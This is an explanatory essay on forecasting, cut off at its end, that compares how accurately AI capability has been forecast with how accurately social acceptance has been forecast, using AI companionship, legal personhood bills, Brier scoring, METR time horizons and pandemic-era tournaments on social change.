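# Forecasting social acceptance of AI companionship and delegation, compared with forecasting AI capability

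## What is being forecast: capability, use and approval

Forecasting the social acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) means predicting how many people will regard a given use of AI as permissible or respectable at a later date. Most AI forecasts instead predict what the systems will be able to do. The two are easy to confuse, because a prediction such as "AI partners will be normal by 2035" could be about software quality, sales, manners or marriage law. A forecaster could be right about one of these and badly wrong about the rest.

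AI companionship is the use of an AI system for friendship, emotional support or romance, whether the product is a dedicated companion app or a general chatbot. Delegation is letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make, such as which applicant to interview or when to sell a share. People judge one another for both practices, so an AI system's capability only partly determines whether people use it in these ways or approve of others doing so.

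### Four quantities

A capability forecast is a prediction of what a technology will be able to do by a given date, such as reach a certain score on a test. Adoption is the share of people who use the technology, and acceptance is the share who regard that use as permissible or respectable. A person can do either without the other. Legal recognition is the status that statutes and courts give the use, such as whether an AI system can be a spouse or a company director.

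Suppose a company sells an AI partner named Iris in a town of 1,000 adults. In blind tests of text conversation, judges find Iris as attentive as a human partner. Three hundred adults talk to it most evenings, but only forty would admit it to a neighbour or a pollster. A hundred and fifty adults think a relationship with Iris is respectable. The law treats Iris as software.

Capability, use, approval and legal status can each change without the others. If the company releases a version that remembers years of conversation, the test score could jump without adding users, because everyone in town who wanted a companion already had one. If the company drops its subscription fee, users could go from 300 to 450 even though the model is the same and people are just as embarrassed to use it. If a well-liked radio presenter mentions on air that she has had an Iris since her divorce, the number of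 people who think it respectable could double, though most of the converts would never want one themselves. If the legislature votes that no machine can be a spouse, 300 people could still talk to Iris that evening as usual.

Idaho banned legal personhood for AI systems in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, in a bill that also covered animals and environmental entities. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes AI as almost an afterthought in the early bills of this kind. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed similar bans, which had little immediate effect because AI systems had no such rights to lose. Meanwhile, some people hold symbolic marriages with chatbots, though US law does not recognise them. *People Are 'Marrying' Chatbots. These Lawmakers Want to Stop Them* (Parham, 2026) describes users who exchange vows with chatbots and a website that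 sells a "certificate of commitment" for $15.

People may likewise delegate decisions to AI systems that the law bars from formal roles. *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025) describes an Ohio proposal that would bar an AI system from being a spouse or an officer, director or manager of a company, and would hold the user or owner responsible for any harm the system caused. Under those clauses, a manager could still let a chatbot choose her suppliers every day, but she would be responsible for any harm that resulted. Parham reports that Delaware's secretary of state, by contrast, wants to create a type of company run entirely by AI systems, so a forecast about the law needs to name a jurisdiction.

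Use and approval can diverge in either direction. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults and found what they call a support-adoption gap, in which people supported the existence of such agents for others far more than for their own use. Approval therefore exceeded willingness to use the agents, though a survey of this kind can't measure actual use.

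Interviews point to secrecy like that in Iris's town. For *The fragility of AI companionship*, Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 people in close relationships with chatbots and found "normative uncertainty", a doubt about whether such intimacy is socially legitimate. Several worried that others would think it shameful or unhealthy. One participant said, "I would wonder why I'm chatting with GPT when I clearly have friends." The participants were volunteers aged 21 to 34, recruited mostly through Chinese social media, so the interviews can't establish how common the shame is. They do make it plausible that some users keep quiet about their use, which would make it harder to measure use by asking people.

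### What people believe about one another

Measures of acceptance count people's own opinions, but people's beliefs about their neighbours may influence them more. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separates two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what people believe others commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what people believe others approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people often do what their neighbours approve of, but they can conflict.

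In one of the experiments, visitors to a hospital returned to their cars in a parking garage and found a handbill under the windscreen wiper. The experimenters had littered the floor for some visitors and cleaned it for others. Overall, 41 per cent of visitors threw the handbill down on the littered floor, compared with 11 per cent on the clean one. The figures were 54 and 6 per cent when an accomplice walked past and dropped a handbill, which drew the visitors' eyes to the floor, and 32 and 14 per cent when the accomplice only walked past. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout, but the visitors saw different evidence of what other people did and paid different amounts of attention to it.

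Littering is a trivial, public act, so the garage experiment is only a loose guide to how people judge relationships with AI. It also relied on litter that people could see, and private use of an AI partner leaves no such evidence. Since 260 of Iris's 300 users hide it, the townspeople may well guess that a few dozen adults have an AI partner and that nearly everyone disapproves, and both guesses would be wrong. A newspaper that printed the true figures could change the descriptive and injunctive norms overnight without changing adoption or acceptance. Anyone predicting whether AI partners will be "normal" therefore has to specify whether they mean the share of people who have one, the share who approve, or what people believe about either share.

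### What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is checkable if someone other than its author could later mark it right or wrong. It must specify a quantity, a date and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for which measurement will decide the outcome. It must also include a probability, or a range with a confidence level ("between 20 and 35 per cent of adults, with 80 per cent confidence"). Finally, it needs a naive benchmark, a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a better method must beat.

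The resolution criterion matters more in social forecasting than it may seem to. For example, a forecast that at least 20 per cent of the town will use Iris is correct if it is resolved by the company's server logs (30 per cent) but wrong if it is resolved by a doorstep survey (4 per cent).

Forecasters who expect the same future can also publish very different numbers because they define companionship differently. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie, 2026) lists companion activities ranging from romantic chat and comfort in loneliness to amusement and personal advice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey that asked UK adults about companionship, social interaction or emotional support, most of which people sought from general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Someone who asks a chatbot to amuse her might count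 under Rainie's list but not in the UK survey. Someone who confides in ChatGPT would count in both but would not appear in any companion app's download figures.

Legal predictions can also be poorly specified, even though a statute has a text and a date. The prediction that Ohio will not accept AI marriage, for example, would come true whether or not the legislature passes House Bill 469, the proposal that Strohacker analyses. The bill would make any attempt at such a marriage void, but AI marriages would have no legal force in Ohio without it either, because, as AI Frontiers notes, no jurisdiction allows them. A checkable version would be that the bill becomes law, with its marriage clause intact, by 31 December 2026, which could be checked against the legislature's public record.

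To put a probability on that, a forecaster can begin with a reference class, the set of past cases she considers similar. Parham counts 23 bills since 2022 on the legal rights AI systems could hold, and four states with laws, which suggests a starting point of roughly one in six (perhaps a little low, as some of the bills were still pending). But all four states had Republican governors and legislatures, as Ohio does. A forecaster who counts only such states would start higher, and there is no rule for choosing the correct class. She can then adjust her estimate as news arrives. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state's lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline. A forecaster who lowered her estimate to 3 per cent at that point would probably be right, but so would one who had predicted no change without following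 the news.

### Scoring a forecast by hand

For probabilities the usual measure comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the version for yes-or-no questions that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared gap over *N* forecasts:

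Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*f* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, 1 is as bad as possible, and a person who answers 50 per cent to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors on "yes" and on "no", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and come out exactly double.)

Suppose a forecaster made four predictions about Iris's town:

| Event by the deadline | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
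| Iris passes a longer blind test | 0.8 | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| At least 400 adults use it, by server logs | 0.6 | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| At least 250 adults call it respectable, by survey | 0.3 | No | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
| The state allows marriage to an AI system | 0.1 | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The errors add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. Most of the error comes from the adoption question, where she gave the wrong outcome the higher probability.

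Whether her score of 0.125 is good depends on the benchmark. If one change in five in her reference class came about by its deadline, a naive forecaster would answer 0.2 every time. The squared errors would be 0.64, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, for a score of 0.19. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the ratio of her score to the benchmark's, or 1 − 0.125/0.19 ≈ 0.34, so she has removed roughly a third of the benchmark's error. A skill score of zero would mean her forecasts were no better than the benchmark, and a negative score would mean they were worse. Brier's benchmark for rain was the frequency in the local climate record, which is the best daily forecast for someone with no skill.

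Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and announces *f*, she expects a score of *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which simplifies to (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). She can change only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, shows that the plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 60 per cent likely does best to announce 100 per cent.

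A related test is calibration, the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events occur. About 70 per cent of the events she calls 70 per cent likely should happen. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more, it rained only half the time, so they were overconfident. Good calibration is not enough, because a forecaster who gives the climate average every morning may be well calibrated without helping anyone tell rainy days from dry ones.

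A weather forecaster can collect 85 outcomes in a season, but someone who predicts attitudes to AI partners ten years ahead may see only a handful in a career. Those few outcomes are also correlated, because one scandal or court ruling would push several of them the same way. We can therefore learn almost nothing about a forecaster's skill from their answers to four questions about Iris's town.

### The claim under test

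Technical progress seems easier to forecast than social response, because anyone can rerun a capability test with the same questions, whereas a measure of acceptance depends on the wording, on who will answer candidly and on events unrelated to the technology. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) points out that predictions can also influence decision-makers, markets or public sentiment, and so make the predicted outcome more likely. A confident forecast that AI partners will soon be respectable might help to make them so. This influence is only limited support for the view that acceptance is harder to forecast, because a capability forecast that sways markets can also draw money into building what it describes.

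A more serious difficulty is that "easier" to forecast can mean smaller errors or more skill, which is improvement over a prediction of no change. Suppose that acceptance of some practice rises by one percentage point a year. Forecasters who predict no change will make small errors every year but show no skill. Suppose also that a test score doubles every year. A forecaster who expects it to rise by only half will make a large error, but one half as large as the error from predicting no change. The social forecast looks easier when judged by raw error but harder when judged by skill, so a comparison that does not specify the measure can come out either way.

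Skill against a naive benchmark is the fairer standard, provided that the forecasts cover similar horizons and were recorded in advance. The claim that capability is easier to forecast gains support if capability forecasts beat their benchmarks by a wider margin than forecasts of adoption and acceptance do, and if their stated ranges contain the outcome about as often as they should while the social ranges do not. It loses support if social forecasts show as much skill. It would also be weaker if, for both capability and social forecasts, those made two years ahead did well and those made twenty years ahead did badly, because the horizon would then matter more than the subject. Adoption and acceptance should be judged separately, since sales might turn out to be as predictable as test scores while opinions did not. Famous blunders are weak evidence because nobody knows how many forgotten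 forecasts of the same kind came true.

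## How well technical progress has been forecast

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reported that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely.

### A hundred predictions from 1967

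Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, describes how the forecasts were graded. Eight experts from industry and universities independently marked each forecast on a five-point scale: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good one that had come true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for plain wrong and 5 for baffling. Albright averaged the eight marks and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45 per cent were accurate by this measure. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcast by satellite directly to homes. The worst-rated included human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence.

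The pass rule affects that 45 per cent. If five judges gave a forecast 2 and three gave it 3, it would average 2.375 and fail, although most of the panel thought it had come true. A forecast with four marks of 1 and four of 3 would average 2 and pass, although half the panel thought it had not happened. A forecast of an invention that arrived in 2004 also failed, since "not yet" earned a 3. The judges agreed most on plainly worded items and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

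Accuracy also varied by subject. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. The abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* lists lifestyle, health and defence among those other fields. Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967. Computing and communications equipment was becoming more capable and cheaper every year, so forecasters could ask what would become affordable if that continued, but they had no comparable data for hibernation.

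This explanation is plausible, but it was offered after the result was known. If the nine fields had been equal in size and each forecast had had an independent 45 per cent chance of being right, at least one field would have reached 80 per cent by luck about one time in eight. The case for steady trends therefore needs support from other forecasts.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, and they listed 25 other innovations separately as "less likely", with odds of up to five to one, or 83 per cent. If they thought each of the hundred was 90 per cent likely, their Brier score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Muehlhauser thinks this is the most likely reading, though they also wrote that they were not trying to predict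 particular aspects of the future. He adds that nobody polled other experts on the same list in 1967, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener knew more than their contemporaries.

### How strict grading changes the score

The blogger Dan Luu graded individual futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and gave most of them far lower marks. He scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 per cent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10 per cent. Several others had written too vaguely to score.

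Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his predictions were correct. According to an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, 115 of 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning a year or two out. Luu checked the list that the article cited and found that 7 per cent were correct. Leniency about dates explains little of this gap, because removing the 12 lowers Kurzweil's figure only to 78 per cent. Most of the gap presumably comes from how closely each grader required events to match the wording of a prediction.

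Kahn and Wiener's 45 per cent and Kurzweil's 7 per cent are not directly comparable, because their predictions differed in how specific they were and how long they had to come true. Kahn and Wiener's "Pervasive business use of computers" had 33 years to come true and contained no number. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, which was specific enough to be proved wrong. The prediction failed partly because he overestimated the gain at the time, putting it at almost half a year per year when it was about 0.2 in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

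A high percentage can also mislead. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, but Caplan mostly made conservative predictions and bet against people whose claims he thought were foolish. Luu concludes that deep knowledge of a field helps, and that futurists who apply one big idea everywhere do badly. But he chose the more accurate forecasters from memory, which he admits could bias the comparison.

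### The tournament of 2022

Forecasts of AI have a shorter record, but many include probabilities and fixed resolution criteria. Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with those answers.

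Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what in fact happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

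These four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones, because the same improvement in language models raised all the scores. But they fit an earlier pattern of underestimating progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran between 2021 and 2023. Progress on tests such as MATH was in the far upper tail of the predictions. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

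The tournament's climate forecasts erred in the opposite direction, overestimating progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The carbon-capture question, at least, depended on how many plants companies would build and run, so it was closer to a forecast of adoption than of a test score.

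Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two naive benchmarks, "no change" and "the trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it did not beat "the trend continues". The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules. The overall result therefore can't show whether a trend line would have beaten people on the AI questions alone.

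### Forecasts for 2025

A survey about a single year produced better forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, reviewed predictions for the end of 2025 by 421 people, most of whom came to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. They were not representative of general opinion, as half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The last column below, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, compares the error of the median forecast with the error of predicting no change. On Cybench, for example, the median forecast was off by 20 points and a prediction of no change by 47, so the forecast's error was 57 per cent smaller.

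| Quantity | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
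| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | Less than zero |

The benchmark forecasts look good, though some look better than they should because of the starting figures used. Around the time the survey opened, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 per cent. Measured from that score, the forecasters removed only 23 per cent of the error. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, so part of their error came from misjudging the companies rather than the models.

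The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Epoch AI shows that an out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the miss. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

The median forecast of public concern missed by less than 1.5 percentage points, compared with 20 points on Cybench. A forecast of no change would have missed by less than 0.2 points, so the median forecaster had negative skill on the one question about public opinion. That is only one question, and Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number. Naming technology as the country's worst problem also differs from disapproving of a particular use of it. Still, the error is what we would expect if people who follow AI closely assumed that the public would soon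 do the same.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80 per cent likely to contain the answer. The answer fell within between 70 and 87 per cent of the ranges for each benchmark, 73 per cent of those for public concern and only 58 per cent of those for revenue. Ranges for technical questions were not always more reliable than ranges for social ones, since those for Cybench contained the answer slightly less often than those for public concern. Because everybody was predicting the same seven outcomes, one unexpected result could make hundreds of ranges wrong at once.

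Forecasters also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median forecasts were 60 per cent for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for autonomy and 30 per cent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 per cent to every question. The ratings depend both on what the models can do and on how OpenAI interprets its own rules.

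We can't tell from the year-ahead survey whether AI has become easier to predict since 2022. Its respondents were enthusiasts forecasting one year ahead, while the earlier forecasters were a mixture of superforecasters and specialists in several fields, looking about three years ahead.

### What makes a series easy to extend

The benchmark forecasts for 2025 partly support Albright's explanation. A quantity is easiest to extrapolate when it has been measured many times on one scale and the inputs that drive it, such as computing power and research spending, grow steadily. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) similarly argued that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been very regular. One reason is that these trends combine many separate advances, so a single failed project barely affects them.

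The best-known series of this kind for AI comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Its researchers time human experts on software tasks, have an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve for how the system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the system itself spends on them. On METR's original tasks, the longest horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). With a horizon of *H*₀ today and a doubling time of *d*, the forecast for *t* months ahead is

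*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

The formula works only while the measurements are reliable. An ordinary benchmark saturates, meaning that scores approach the maximum and no longer distinguish a good system from a better one. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later systems, because tests hard enough for them do not exist yet. A time horizon has no maximum, but evaluators can run out of long tasks. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure.

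Adding harder tasks extends the series but may change its scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared METR's old and new sets of tasks and found that a doubling of the time horizon on the old set corresponded to a rise of about 2.3 times on the new one. The estimate is rough because it rests on seven systems, but it suggests that a forecaster who joined the two series could mistake a change of test for faster progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that even within one set, going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

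*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale to try to avoid saturation. The best systems improved by 0.55 units a year on that scale, and at that rate they would gain another 1.65 units in three years. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend.

New training methods can change what drives progress. *METR Time Horizons* reports that growth sped up after 2024, from roughly threefold to tenfold a year, and links this to the expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It predicted that growth would slow again once this training took up a large part of computing budgets. Someone extrapolating from the data up to 2023 could not have foreseen the change.

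Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and progress on those tasks is also the easiest to chart. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued in November 2026, but that models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so the benchmark may still be right about what it measures, but an accurate forecast of benchmark results could be a very poor forecast of how well AI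 does this work.

### A regular trend and an uncertain date

People planning for a new capability usually need a date, which a regular trend may not provide. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, describes her difficulty forecasting progress in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January 2026, when the longest 50 per cent horizon was about five hours, she expected it to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66. By March she had raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours.

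Her series was regular, but she had several doubling times to choose from. The average since 2019 was 212 days, which implied about 16 hours by the end of 2026. The average since 2024 was 118 days, which implied 43 hours, and the rate for 2025 alone implied 54. A 40-hour horizon is three doublings from five hours, so it would arrive in late September 2027 at the slowest rate and in mid-November 2026 at the fastest. Someone who needed to know whether it would come before a budget or election between those dates could get either answer, depending on the rate used.

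The gap between forecasts that assume different doubling times also widens the further ahead they look. With doubling times of 212 and 118 days, the forecast dates differ by 282 days after three doublings and 564 days after six. The faster rate doesn't always give the better forecast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls having thought that an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a reasonable possibility. Progress sped up that year, but by much less than that would have required.

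Expert panels have missed dates by more. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed. In a later round, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecasts for METR's 80 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before that survey ended.

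Forecast dates are even less reliable when the event lies beyond anything yet measured. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted in November that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had assigned a probability below 4 per cent to the acceleration they now inferred from new evidence. The most bullish of them had given even odds that such a system would arrive before 2029.

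The objection is sound, but it matters less for fast trends, because the error in a forecast date is roughly the error in the level divided by the speed of change. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's figures and found that mistakes in the human timings could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, while the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about eight months at the old rate and four at the 2025 rate.

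The same calculation gives much larger timing errors for a quantity that changes slowly. If acceptance of AI partners rises by one percentage point a year, a forecaster who starts from a survey that overstates it by five points will predict every threshold five years too early.

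## How well social adoption and attitude change have been forecast

Few people have made numerical, dated forecasts of social attitudes, so the record is much thinner than the one for technology. The most systematic forecasts come from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when social scientists tried to predict how American opinion and mood would change. The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) found in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* that the social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules or members of the public.

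### Two tournaments during the pandemic

The organisers chose 12 monthly series for the United States. Three were political: support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and polarisation, measured as the gap between Republican and Democratic approval ratings. Three more covered life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion, all estimated from the language of Twitter posts. The other six covered bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the stereotype linking careers with men. For each bias, one series tracked openly stated attitudes and another tracked implicit associations, which psychologists infer from a timed sorting test.

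In May 2020, 86 teams of scientists looked at 39 months of past data and submitted 359 forecasts, each with monthly figures for the following year. In November, with six more months of data, 120 teams submitted 546 forecasts for the remaining six months. Teams chose which data series to forecast and which methods to use.

Because the series used different scales, the organisers scored the forecasts with the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). It divides a team's average miss by the average amount the series used to move in a month:

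MASE = average |forecast − outcome| ÷ average |monthly change in the past data|

A score of 1 means that a team's forecasts missed by as much, on average, as predicting no change from month to month would have missed in the past data. For example, if the share of people who call AI partners respectable has typically moved by half a point a month, a team that misses by 1.5 points on average scores 3.

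A score of 1 is a demanding standard for a forecast a year ahead, because it means matching the accuracy of someone who repeats last month's figure and gets a new figure every month. If a series moves randomly from month to month, its typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of months. A forecast of no change would then score about 1.8 averaged over six months and 2.4 averaged over twelve, even though no better forecast exists. The scientists' average scores ranged from about 1.0 on the easiest series to 5.9 on the hardest in the first round, and from 0.8 to 4.2 in the second. Some of these scores are poor, but a score above 1 doesn't by itself show a lack of skill.

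Comparisons with other forecasts of the same months are more informative. The organisers simulated three naive benchmarks: the average of past data, a random walk, and a straight line fitted to part of that data.

| | May 2020 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Months forecast | 12 | 6 |
| Series on which scientists beat all three benchmarks | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Series on which scientists beat the average of the three | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

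Beating all three benchmarks is a harsh test, since nobody could know in advance which would do best. The scientists tended to do worse than the benchmarks' average in the first round. In the second, the scientists' errors were roughly 30 per cent smaller than that average. On polarisation, however, the straight-line benchmark had only about half the scientists' error.

The organisers also gave the first-round data to 802 Americans recruited online. Overall, their forecasts did not differ significantly in accuracy from the scientists'. The scientists did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and the two gender series, but the evidence for a real difference was strong only for life satisfaction.

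### What the better teams did

About four in ten forecasts used only theory or intuition, and these were less accurate than forecasts based on past data. In the first round, forecasts based on data were more accurate than the public's, but those without data were not. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones, and allowing for the course of the pandemic did not improve accuracy. Teams also did better if a member had published research on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. A team's confidence in its forecast was unrelated to the forecast's accuracy.

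These advantages were small. The full statistical model explained 31 per cent of the variation in accuracy, but most of that came from differences between the 12 series, and the features of the teams and their methods accounted for only about 4 per cent. The subject of a forecast was therefore a much better guide to its accuracy than the team that made it. Only one of the first round's top teams was among the winners of the second, although teams that did well on a series in the first round tended to do somewhat better than others on the same series in the second.

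Forecasts improved in the second round, but the shorter horizon of six months instead of twelve does not explain why. In the first round, the average error was larger for the first six months (3.16) than for the last six (2.59). Many series had moved sharply when the pandemic began and later drifted back, while the teams had started from the last figures in their data, which ended in March 2020.

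Among teams that entered both rounds, the average error for November to April fell from 2.54 in forecasts made in May to 1.99 in those made in the autumn. New data seem to explain the improvement. Practice and feedback apparently added little, because newcomers in November were as accurate as teams revising their earlier forecasts.

### How much to blame on the pandemic

The pandemic inflated the error scores because their denominator came from the calmer years before it. The organisers chose topics because existing theories linked them to disease or isolation, so they were testing those theories in unusual conditions. They acknowledge that social scientists might forecast more accurately in normal times.

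The shock explains large errors better than it explains why the scientists did no better than lay forecasters and simple rules, since it affected all three. Simple rules might have been harder to beat in a calm year, because a forecast of no change does well when little changes.

Poor measurement doesn't explain the pattern either. The political series, which came from many nationally representative polls, were among the hardest to forecast, while the gender series, which came from volunteers on a website, were among the easiest. Series that had varied more in the past tended to produce larger errors, though the relationship was weak in the first round. The organisers suspect that many findings from experiments on individuals don't apply to whole societies. None of the 12 series measured approval of a new technology, so the tournaments are only indirect evidence about AI companionship.

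A companion project published in *American Psychologist* tested more casual predictions over longer periods. *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2023) describes its four studies. In April 2020, 401 psychological scientists from 39 countries estimated how much trust, individualism, depression and other measures would change in the United States over six months, one year and two years. After the first peak of the pandemic, another 316 scientists and a nationally representative sample of 394 Americans made similar estimates.

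The scientists were again no more accurate than the public, and neither expertise in the topic nor experience helped. But the scientists were less confident than the public, so they seem to have had a better sense of how little they knew. That matters because the researchers also found 719 judgements about the pandemic's effects by 213 scientists in news articles, where readers could easily have taken these judgements for expert forecasts.

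The two projects had different results on whether knowing the topic helps. Tournament teams had a chart of past data and forecast a figure for each month, whereas scientists in the other project gave quick estimates of percentage change. Knowledge of a subject may improve a forecast only when the forecaster also has the data. In *The limits of expert judgment*, Hutcherson and Varnum conclude from the two projects they worked on that a policymaker who relied on social scientists to predict how people would react to the pandemic would have been badly advised.

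### Picturephone

The tournaments provide no evidence about forecasts for products that few people have used, so we turn to individual forecasts. The first is about Picturephone, a video telephone service that the American telephone company AT&T launched in Pittsburgh in 1970. In 1968, AT&T's chairman told the *New York Times* that the service would be in "very considerable use within less than ten years", according to Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)*.

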